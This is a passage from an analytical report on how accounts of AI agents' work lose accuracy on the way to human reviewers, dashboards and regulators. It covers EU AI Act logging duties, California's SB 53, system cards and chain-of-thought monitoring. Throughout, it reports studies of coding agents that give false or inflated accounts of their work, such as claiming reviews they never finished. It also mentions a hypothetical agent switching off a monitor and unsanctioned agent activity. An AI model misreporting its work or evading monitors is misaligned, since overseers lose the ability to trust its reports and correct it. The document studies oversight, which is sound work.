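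Dealing with a false claim took a median of three further messages from the user and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent activity. This is a modest burden for one developer already at the keyboard, but these figures are a poor guide to the consequences when nobody challenges the claim and it ends up on a dashboard.

### Why the rates range from 2% to 80%

Published rates for false or misleading reports differ widely, even when studies draw on the same corpus. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), a post by the AI research organisation Transluce, reports severe overselling in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 22.58% for inaccurate self-reporting, from a collection of 20,574 sessions that includes part of SWE-chat.

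| Study | What the percentage describes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete file reviews with a misleading report | 80.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | Sampled work reports with at least one unfaithful claim | 37.24% |
| Tang and colleagues | Problems raised by developers that involved an inaccurate self-report | 22.58% |
| Wang and colleagues | Final reports on newly built agents that the builder's own records contradict | 14% |
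| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | Sessions with severe overselling | 1.8% |

An example from the Transluce post illustrates the differences. A user complained that a link was missing from a web page. The agent found the cause, published the corrected code and listed the link under "Verified working". But the page required a login that the agent didn't have, so it had never seen the link. Transluce counts this as a borderline case of overselling, and not a severe one. A severe case must have serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live, or be flagrant, such as inventing test results. Yang and colleagues would probably call the claim unfaithful, because it goes beyond what the records establish. Tang and colleagues would count it only if the developer complained about it in the conversation.

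The error rate also depends on whether one counts reports or claims, because a report with many claims has more chances to contain a false one. The reports that Yang and colleagues sampled held at least 319 unfaithful claims, and 409 of those reports contained 2,356 claims whose accuracy the researchers could determine. Probably more than one in eight claims were therefore unfaithful, compared with more than one in three reports that contained at least one such claim.

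The 22.58% from Tang and colleagues is a share of 16,118 objections by developers, not of reports or sessions, so it would rise if agents improved at everything except reporting. This may be happening, since objections became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026 while the share about inaccurate reports grew. But the growth wasn't statistically significant within either code-editor or command-line sessions. Inaccurate reports made up a higher share of objections in command-line sessions, which became more common, and this could account for some of the overall increase.

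OverclaimBench's 80.4% rate of misleading reports covers only incomplete reviews. Across all runs the rate is 54.6%, which is more relevant to someone who receives a report without knowing whether the review was complete. That is still higher than the rate Yang and colleagues found, most likely because reading hundreds of files is tedious and it is easy to claim to have read them.

All of these studies concern software work or the review of files. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for similar data on agents that operate ordinary computer programs and considered two datasets. One recorded clicks and screen coordinates but no text by the agent, and they didn't manage to process the other in time. An agent that answers customers or handles insurance claims may report more or less accurately than a coding agent. Coding agents also leave unusually good evidence, since a log shows whether a test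 ran. A report that a customer was satisfied would be much harder to check.

### Do agents know that their reports are false?

A false report could come from deception, carelessness or honest confusion, and most of these studies deliberately don't try to determine which. Smyth and colleagues define an overclaim by comparing the report with the agent's own record, so they don't have to infer what the agent intended. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say they can't tell from their data why reports drift towards abandoned plans. The models may have learned to write coherent stories, or they may use the plan as an outline for the summary.

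The Transluce post comes closest to addressing intent. Its definition of flagrant behaviour includes cases where the agent writes in its reasoning that a claim is false but makes it anyway. Such evidence is rare. In the SWE-chat release that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, only 11.5% of sessions contained any recorded reasoning, and the typical entry was 40 characters long. The other records often don't help either. Tang and colleagues could not tell from the logs what caused 48% of the inaccurate self-reports.

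Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could produce false reports without any plan to deceive. If the people or programs grading an agent's work see only a convincing summary, they may reward the agent whether or not it did the work, and may even mark it down for honestly admitting a gap. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported. Training would then never have distinguished finishing a task from saying it was finished, and the difference would appear only when the work became long and dull. OverclaimBench doesn't test either explanation.

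Some evidence supports the first. OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench.

Newer models may or may not solve the problem. In the delegation experiment, more capable models were about as likely as weaker ones from the same company to mislead when they had read only part of the files. But OverclaimBench didn't include GPT-6 Astra, which Yang and colleagues used to build a detector of unfaithful claims. A firm that changes its model would therefore have to measure again, using its own logs and the kinds of work its agents do.

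## Can people absorb what logs, dashboards and approval prompts send them?

Even an accurate report has no effect until someone reads it and responds. The human reader is therefore the last transducer in the chain, turning text, charts and prompts into a decision. Readers have limited time and attention, and they tend to notice what experience has taught them to look for.

### How long the reading takes

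Suppose the invented firm wants somebody to read every self-report and allows two minutes for each. A day's 1,000 reports then take about 33 hours to read. One person working eight hours a day reads 240, leaving 760 unread. If they read the reports in order, they finish the sixth day's reports at the end of day 25, which puts them 19 days behind. By the end of the quarter they are 69 days behind.

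Beer's second principle, that a channel must be faster than its source, explains why the firm needs more readers than the average load suggests. Five readers can handle 1,200 reports a day, 200 more than arrive. If all five spend a day in training, they need five more working days to clear the backlog. At first, each new report waits for most of a working day. That delay breaks Beer's fourth principle, which allows no lags, and may be too long if an agent has just published a password.

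Two minutes is enough to read four claims, but probably not to check them. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six small programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, and the participants decided when it was ready to hand over. In two of the six tasks, the researchers planted a silent defect in the agent's code, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. They had warned all participants that these checks covered only basic functionality.

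Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks, or 39%. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the defect after they found it. Still, at 10.8 minutes a session, checking the fleet's daily work would take 180 hours, or a full working day for 23 people. The participants were also checking single functions, which are simpler than many of the jobs firms give to agents.

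### What readers notice

Programming skill limited reviewers as well as time. Beginners caught 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These rates are rough, because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but they fit Dan Davies's reading of Beer, in which a receiver takes in only what it already has a structure for. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so a firm that picks reviewers because they use agents every day may be selecting for the wrong skill.

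Attention also seems to fade quickly. In another two of the six tasks, the agent's code failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and some participants contributed more than one task. If the effect is real, a warning makes people more careful only for minutes.

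### Does more detail help?

An obvious remedy for overseers missing things is to show them more information or present it better. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tried this, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and lists its actions alongside screenshots and summaries.

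In the first study, participants found the lists long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that mattered. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve attempts produced a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, the agent logged that it had put three items in a shopping cart. The cart held two, but the participant read the log and believed it.

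The second study compared three kinds of summary. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a checklist of requirements the answer had to meet. Each format came with different questions, which may account for some of the gap. But a flowchart shows little except the agent's process, and participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the process looked reasonable.

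For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the checklist and linked each item to the relevant part of the log. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old interface and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts of wrongly accepted and rejected answers below are calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

| Result | Old interface | New interface |
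|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new interface saved some time, but participants accepted exactly as many wrong answers as before and were more confident in them. The study had twelve participants, so its estimates are uncertain, and the rise in confidence about wrong answers is barely statistically significant. Participants could use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the interface's effect.

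The misplaced confidence plausibly arose because the interface put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's own log recorded as met, even if the log was wrong. The researchers had improved the presentation of the agent's account, but not its accuracy.

People and software agents can both fail to use evidence that is in front of them. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model review the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

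### The shortcuts people take

Developers who oversee agents at work have mostly stopped trying to read everything. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Few watched the agents work. Participants did most of their checking afterwards, and it took a lot of work because each time they asked for a correction, they felt they had to review the whole result again in case the agent had changed something else.

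The developers coped by taking shortcuts. Some judged the work by the agent's plan, which is risky because agents often abandon planned steps, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found. Others relied on passing tests, which don't reveal silent defects. Many made spot checks or skimmed the code and the agent's summary. In unfamiliar areas, some trusted the agent. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it all "looked legit".

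Dhanorkar and her co-authors regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That is fair given the hours involved, but an unavoidable shortcut can still be unreliable, and the interviews can't show how often each shortcut fails. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most delegated small tasks, which are easier to check. One developer still read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked.

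*I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same thing happening within a single task. Four software engineers asked an agent to write a script that copied data between spreadsheets. They paid close attention to the plan, but two looked away while the agent worked, and most checked only whether the finished spreadsheet was right. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script contained, and only two could explain what the first one did.

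Four people are too few to generalise from, and the number of functions may be irrelevant to the decision. The engineer whose remark gave the paper its title also noticed that the output was inconsistent and made the agent correct it. Checking the output was enough to catch that fault, but it would not have revealed a script that also sent a copy of the data somewhere else.

### Approval fatigue

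Many agents stop to ask for permission before they run a command. This lets a person decide at the right moment, but they have to do so repeatedly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the result as approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The best usage figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, which replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

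The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers usually are. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic filter. Even so, the decline within sessions is consistent with fatigue.

According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports it examines. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking.

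Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. A yes-or-no reply to a plan can therefore carry up to 0.96 bits of information, while a reply to a permission request can carry only about 0.19. Users may reject plans more often because a plan describes the whole job in ordinary language before any work has begun, or because rejecting a plan may just mean asking for a better one. Anthropic's figures don't show which of these reasons matters most.

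### What a reviewer can't say with one button

Permission prompts usually give the reviewer little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in real products show the raw command on a single line. The command may not reveal its effects. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the prompt is a request to run a script called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script.

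The reply is just as narrow. Suppose one of the fleet's agents asks to run a script that clears out old files. The reviewer might have any of these thoughts:

| What the reviewer thinks | Button |
|---|---|
| I have checked this and it is safe | Approve |
| I haven't read this, but I need the work to continue | Approve |
| Do this, but make a backup first | Reject |
| Delete the temporary files and nothing else | Reject |
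| Stay away from customer data, whatever command you use | Reject |
| I can't tell what this would do | Reject |

If all six are equally likely, identifying which one the reviewer has in mind takes about 2.6 bits, but the button conveys only 0.92 bits. The agent receives the same signal whether the reviewer considered the request carefully or approved it because they were tired, and anyone who later counts approvals can't tell the two apart.

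The fifth thought causes the most trouble, because the reviewer objects to a purpose but can use the button only to refuse a command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports on a software practitioner who refused several requests, after which the agent tried another approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the boundary they had meant to set. An agent should often look for another route, for instance when it can finish a job without opening a sensitive file, but it can't learn from a bare "no" which routes are acceptable.

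Four of the twelve participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to suggest an alternative instead of just accepting or rejecting. A text box would allow this, but few people will still write a careful sentence after dozens of prompts in a day.

### How many words can a manager check in a day?

Dan Davies asks how many words of ordinary business English a manager can check for accuracy and sense in a day before their mind wanders. He gives no figure but suggests looking at newspaper editors and the compliance departments of investment banks. The question matters because many plans for using AI assume that language models will produce most of the work and a knowledgeable person will check it. If the fleet's 1,000 daily self-reports average 150 words each, they total 150,000 words a day, the length of a long novel.

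Davies doubts that anyone will settle on a reliable number. People differ, everyone wants to seem like an exceptional supervisor, and companies like to believe that their own staff can beat the standard. People can also lose their judgement without noticing, unlike an exhausted runner, who knows at once that their legs have stopped working.

Suppose 30 of the fleet's 1,000 daily reports hide a serious fault, and the firm has enough people to read every report. If the readers are alert, they catch half of the faults, and 98.5% of the work they accept is sound. If they are exhausted, they catch one fault in twenty, and that share falls to 97.1%. Their daily rejections fall from about 15 to one or two, so they and their manager could easily think the agents had improved.

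People's confidence doesn't reliably show whether they have missed something. In the programming experiment, participants who missed a silent defect rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Halfway through, all participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They then caught 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36, though practice may also have helped. Their average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

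Dissanayake and colleagues got a more useful answer by asking participants how thoroughly they had checked. Their ratings averaged 4.14 for the defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. The ratings were informative mainly when compared with the same person's usual score, so a firm couldn't use them to rank its reviewers.

The damage may also build up over years. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseers lose skill because people who only review work get less practice in the skills that reviewing requires. Their position paper draws on research into automation and other uses of AI, so it doesn't measure how quickly this happens to people overseeing agents. But if advanced programmers really are three times as good as beginners at catching silent defects, a firm whose reviewers stop programming could end up catching far fewer of them.

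### Reading only what matters

One reply is that nobody needs to read every report, as long as somebody selects the right ones. Beer would have agreed, since managers can't do without attenuation. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about targeted approaches, such as concentrating on borderline cases.

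Some problems also don't show up in individual decisions, however carefully overseers review them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, point out that overseers can work with combined data over days or weeks, for example to see whether a system treats different groups of people fairly.

Experienced users already seem to be getting more selective about what they review. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which these users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often, so fewer approvals don't necessarily mean less oversight.

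The arithmetic also supports selection. At 10.8 minutes a session, one reviewer can check 44 sessions a day. If a program chooses those 44 and includes 27 of the 30 faulty ones, a reviewer who catches half the faults they see will find 13 or 14. The same person skimming 240 randomly chosen reports would come across only about seven faults, and would probably miss some of those.

Software can be good at this kind of selection. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic filter blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. The testers refused only six that the filter had let through, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the filter would have blocked. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

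A program can select the right sessions for review only if its input includes the relevant activity. Anthropic's filter runs directly on the agent's actions. A program that selected sessions from self-reports would miss whatever the agents left out, however carefully the reviewer checked the 44 it picked.

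## What survives on the way to auditors and public regulators?

A manager at the invented firm who doubts a dashboard figure can ask an engineer to show them the log. An official in another city sees only what the law requires companies to send and what the official has the power and staff to obtain. The main instruments differ mostly in who summarises the activity and whether the outside body can check what the summary was based on. In the table, "provider" means the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market.

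| Instrument | Who condenses | What the outside body receives | Can it demand the underlying record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU logging rules for high-risk systems | The provider, by choosing which events to log | Nothing, unless it asks | Yes, if it gives reasons |
| EU serious-incident report | The provider | A report, within 2 to 15 days | Yes, if it gives reasons |
| Model report under the EU code of practice | The model's developer | A detailed report to the EU's AI Office | Yes, under the AI Act |
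| Summaries under California's SB 53 | The developer | Some published, some sent privately to a state office | That office has no express power to |
| System card | The developer | A public document | No |

### Logs that stay with the company

The EU's AI Act (2024) applies its heaviest duties to high-risk systems, mainly those used in sensitive areas such as recruitment and education or as safety parts of regulated products. These duties probably wouldn't apply to the invented firm's coding agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent that screens CVs as high-risk and lists lighter duties for one that writes code. So suppose the firm also buys a recruiting agent that ranks 500 job applications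 a day.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks, monitoring the system after its sale, and helping the company that uses it monitor its operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. These include the start and end of each use, the database searched and the people who verified the result.

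The recruiting agent's provider decides which events are relevant. One provider might log a single line per application, such as "ranked 212th", while another logs every search the agent ran and every criterion it applied. Both could argue they comply. Technical standards may narrow the choice, but Nannini and colleagues report that in early 2026 the main draft covering logging was still a confidential working document. At that time, the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises advanced AI, had published no guidance specifically on agents.

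*Article 14* of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, but a well-designed system can still have a careless overseer. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors miss how people exercised their oversight. Timestamps help a little, because they can show that a recruiter who confirmed 500 rankings in an hour spent an average of about seven seconds on each. But the log won't show whether anyone had told the recruiter that they could overrule the agent.

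None of this goes to a regulator automatically. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the rule, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. An authority can obtain them with a "reasoned request" under Article 21, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. Article 74, also reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gives the authority full access to the documentation and training data where it needs them. Source code is harder to get because the authority must show that it needs the code and that other checks have fallen short.

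These are strong legal powers, but a distant authority needs a reason to use them, which usually comes from a complaint, an incident report or a summary. Suppose the agent unfairly rejects an applicant in January. In September, she learns that it rejected other people in the same way, and she complains. The authority now has a reason to ask for the January logs, but the provider may have lawfully deleted them in July.

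The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives the AI Office wider powers over the systems it supervises. Most of these systems either run on a general-purpose model developed by the same provider or are built into very large online platforms. The Office's inspectors can enter premises, copy records and question staff. The Office can also order a company to retain data. Such an order would have saved the January logs, but nobody knew in time that they mattered.

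The amended Act treats omission and distortion somewhat differently. A company may decline a simple request for information, but any answer it gives must be correct and not misleading. When the Office makes the request by formal decision, it must also warn the company about fines for incomplete answers.

### Duties that have not started

The July amendment to the AI Act postponed the rules on logging, human oversight and log access for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Older guides give the earlier date of August 2026.

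Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their providers later change the design significantly. A provider that releases the recruiting agent in November 2027 and leaves its design unchanged may never have to keep these logs. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

It is less clear whether incident reports are already required. The duty to file them is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general start date did not move. On a literal reading, the duty has applied since August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them does not apply until December 2027. The exemption for existing systems also seems to cover the whole Act except its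 outright prohibitions. The duty therefore probably has little practical effect yet, though the amended text doesn't settle the point expressly.

### What an incident report carries

Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have done so. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or the company using the system becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if somebody died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

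Two details fit Beer's principles well. A provider may send an incomplete report first and a full one later, so the authority can act on early information. The provider must also tell the authority before changing the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. This preserves evidence that a written report might leave out.

But the deadline starts only when somebody recognises the incident. Suppose the recruiting agent marks down everyone who has taken parental leave. Breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights count as serious incidents, so this pattern could well qualify. Each rejection looks ordinary alone, and the recruiters may never compare enough of them to notice the pattern. The company could then leave the incident unreported for years without missing a deadline. In Dan Davies's terms, the law specifies the translation but leaves the reception, which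 here means noticing the pattern, to chance.

Once somebody notices, the information crosses several boundaries. The recruiters tell their managers, who tell the provider. The provider investigates and reports to a national authority, which must notify the Commission. The provider's investigation is the main filter, because the provider assesses whether its own product caused the harm.

### Reports about models

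Regulators also receive reports about the general-purpose models that agents run on. The EU has separate rules for these models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk", a category that includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the EU published in July 2025.

Under the code's chapter on safety and security, a developer gives the AI Office a model report at about the time of release. It covers the model's intended behaviour, the tests and their results, the safeguards, and the developer's reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. The code also asks for a few randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which let officials check the developer's conclusions against samples it didn't select. The AI Act also lets the Commission demand further documents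 and evaluate the model itself.

A model report is the most detailed of these filings, but it describes a model before most customers have used it. If the invented firm's agents start deleting tests in March, a report from the previous autumn can at most include a warning that the model behaved this way in testing.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It applies to developers of the largest models and places the most duties on those with annual revenues above $500 million. When these higher-revenue developers release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment of models used inside the company, every three months or on another reasonable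 schedule.

These filings condense test results at least twice, since an assessment condenses many tests and the summary condenses the assessment. Suppose a developer runs an internal agent 2,000 times, and the agent switches off a monitor in three of those runs. "We assessed the risk of loss of control as low" may be a fair summary of this result, but a developer could write the same sentence after zero such runs, or after thirty. The Act sets no minimum level of detail for the summaries, so it does not prevent a developer from filing the same summary for all three results.

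The Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An investigation or lawsuit might reveal the full assessment, but the Act gives the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the quarterly summaries, no express power to demand it. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. They must then describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers can at least see that something is missing, which they usually can't tell from an agent's self-report.

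### System cards

A developer publishes a system card with a new model to describe how it tested the model and what it found. Journalists, customers and outside researchers rely on these cards, and a developer can use one to publish the summaries that SB 53 requires. The developer chooses the tests, runs them and writes the card, so in Beer's terms it controls both the attenuation and the transducer.

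OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a useful example because it contains bad news about the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. Developers use other AI models to check this text for signs of harmful plans. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes the card's statement that Astra shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The card also discloses that Astra can do far more tasks without writing down any reasoning.

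The card gives figures for how well monitors perform with and without access to the reasoning. It does not give a full set of scores for faithfulness, which is whether the written reasoning matches the computation that produced the answer. Readers therefore learn how often the monitor caught bad behaviour in the tests, but can't quantify how far to trust the reasoning it read. The press reported that Astra uses a "looped" design that lets it do more reasoning out of sight, but OpenAI had not categorically confirmed this. Outsiders can't tell how much of the decline came from the design and how much from training, though knowing this would affect what they expect from the next model.

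Davies and Bearman checked whether such gaps are common. They drew up 21 candidate measures, chose five, and compared them with the system cards and published research of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026. All three companies received the same marks.

| Measure | What an outsider could learn from it | Disclosure by all three companies |
|---|---|---|
| Access to raw reasoning and details of the model's design | Whether the model still needs to reason in text | Partial |
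| Naturalness | Whether a person can follow the reasoning | Partial, with different definitions |
| Faithfulness | Whether the text reflects the real computation | Partial, and no company reports a full set of tests |
| Detection | How much harmful behaviour the monitor misses | Partial, with no common test |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with actions alone | Full, but with different tests |

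The paper concludes that developers could feasibly report the full set, because each measure has been reported by at least one company. This is somewhat generous, since four of the five have not been fully disclosed by any company. Even the uplift results, which got full marks, can't be compared between companies, because each chose its own tasks and conditions.

Davies and Bearman recommend specifying what developers should disclose and letting them choose the test, so that companies can use the best current methods and can't simply train for a fixed benchmark. But this leads to the same lack of comparability that they complain about. A regulator reading three companies' cards could see that each company reports a detection score, but not which company's monitor works best.

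A score also can't show whether the company is using the monitor. Davies and Bearman describe an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face as arguably the most significant acknowledged case of unsanctioned activity by AI agents. OpenAI said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the behaviour if it had been running. The public could not have learned from a detection rate in a system card that the monitor was off. Davies and Bearman ask developers to state how the monitor they tested differs from the one in use, but whether it covers all the relevant traffic is outside their scope.

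Their study is similarly limited because it relies on public documents. A "partial" mark may reflect what a company publishes rather than what it measures, and they recommend repeating the audit with access inside the companies.

### A complete log that can't answer the question

The losses described so far all come from shortening a record. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) argues that a record can include every action and still not show the fact needed to apply a law. Janssen considers yes-or-no questions about particular events, such as whether protected data left a company or whether a person could have stopped an agent. A record answers such a question only if some procedure can derive the correct answer from its contents.

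His main example is an information barrier, which banks use to keep unpublished news about takeovers away from their traders. Agent A may read documents in the "deal room", where the bank keeps such news. Agent B may send messages to the traders. With some invented details added, the log for one morning might read as follows:

| Time | Action | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | A reads document 81 | Yes |
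| 10:04 | A writes to the shared notes | Yes |
| 10:05 | B reads the shared notes | Yes |
| 10:07 | B sends message 12 to the traders | Yes |

Suppose that on Monday, A copied a takeover price into the notes and B passed it on. On Tuesday, A's note was about a meeting room and B's message was about the canteen. If the times also match, the two days have identical logs. Any procedure that uses only the log must give the same answer for both days, so it will be wrong about one of them. If the bank sealed the log cryptographically, it could prove that nobody had altered it, but the auditor still couldn't tell the two days apart.

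Janssen says the record needs two additions, typing and a relation. Typing attaches legal categories to the events, for example by marking document 81 as confidential takeover news and the traders as people who must not receive it. The relation connects the events, in this case by showing that message 12 was derived from document 81. The auditor needs the typing to know that the document was confidential and the relation to know that the message drew on it.

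In Beer's terms, the log does not distinguish between two states that the law treats differently, even though it has an entry for every action. Adding more entries of the same kind wouldn't separate them.

The example works partly because the log is sparse. Janssen's "bare" log records only that an action happened, when, and whether the rules allowed it. The logs of the coding agents discussed earlier also contain commands and their results. If the bank had kept the text of message 12, and that text gave the takeover price, a compliance officer could spot the breach without any special labels. Janssen accepts that a record may carry typing and relations in an equivalent form, and that the criterion may be trivial if existing logs already do. But the text alone won't always be enough. If the message said "sell Acme" and a newspaper had reported Acme's troubles at 10:06, the officer would still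 need to know where B got the idea.

On a strict definition of "derived from", the barrier held only if B would have sent the same message whatever the deal room contained. A log cannot establish this because it records only one run. A practical alternative is to tag confidential material and follow the tag wherever software copies it. This works for a single run, but the tag is lost if an agent summarises the document in its own words without recording the source, or if an employee reads the material on one screen and types it into another.

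Janssen applies the same reasoning to human oversight under the AI Act. A log may show that an agent made a payment without showing that anyone had the authority and time to stop it. A company could therefore satisfy part of the logging duty in Article 12 and still be unable to show that the oversight required by Article 14 was possible. Janssen doesn't claim that the Act requires such labels or links. Adding them wouldn't guarantee good oversight either, because a company can label its records falsely.

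The criterion is nearly true by definition, since a record can't supply a fact it lacks. Janssen has designed an experiment to test whether it matters in practice. Three panels of experts would judge the same cases. The first would get only the log, the second would get the log and the links between events, and the third would get the log, the links and legal labels. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about relations, the criterion would be false or trivial in that setting.

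Janssen has not yet recruited the panels. None of them would see the kind of detailed log that many agents already produce, so even if the labelled records clearly did better, the result would not show how they compare with such logs.

### Why a single audit is a poor fit

Like *The CASE Framework*, Janssen argues that a single audit is the wrong kind of instrument if it is the only oversight of agents that keep choosing new paths. He presents this as a qualitative application of Ashby's law and says it isn't an information-theoretic proof. He counts neither the agents' variety nor the auditor's, so the law can't establish his conclusion here.

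Auditors who read a sample of sessions can miss rare faults. If a fault occurs in one session in 1,000, an auditor who reads 100 randomly chosen sessions has about a 10% chance of seeing it. Reading 3,000 sessions would raise the chance to about 95%. But no sample would reveal a fault that begins a month later, when the firm switches to a new model.

A single audit is better suited to facts that stay fixed. An auditor can check that the agents have no password for the payments system, and that finding holds until somebody changes the access rules. Until then, the agents can't reach the payments system, whatever they choose to do. A single audit is therefore weakest where the agents have the most freedom.

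Gardhouse and colleagues make a similar argument on legal grounds. The AI Act, they argue, assumes systems with clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, and its mechanisms for intermittent oversight do not equip regulators to watch agents and intervene where necessary. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

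### The case for short filings

The most practical objection to regulators demanding everything is that they couldn't read it. The invented firm's logs alone would keep 21 people busy every day, so a national authority that received the logs of 50 such firms would need more than 1,000 readers. Gardhouse and colleagues say that governments already struggle to provide the expertise and money that supervising agents requires.

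Confidentiality is another good reason. The recruiting agent's logs would contain the work histories of hundreds of applicants a day, most of whom never agreed to share them with the state. Logs can also reveal a firm's customers, prices and unreleased products. The AI Office must protect business secrets when it discloses its files and publishes its decisions.

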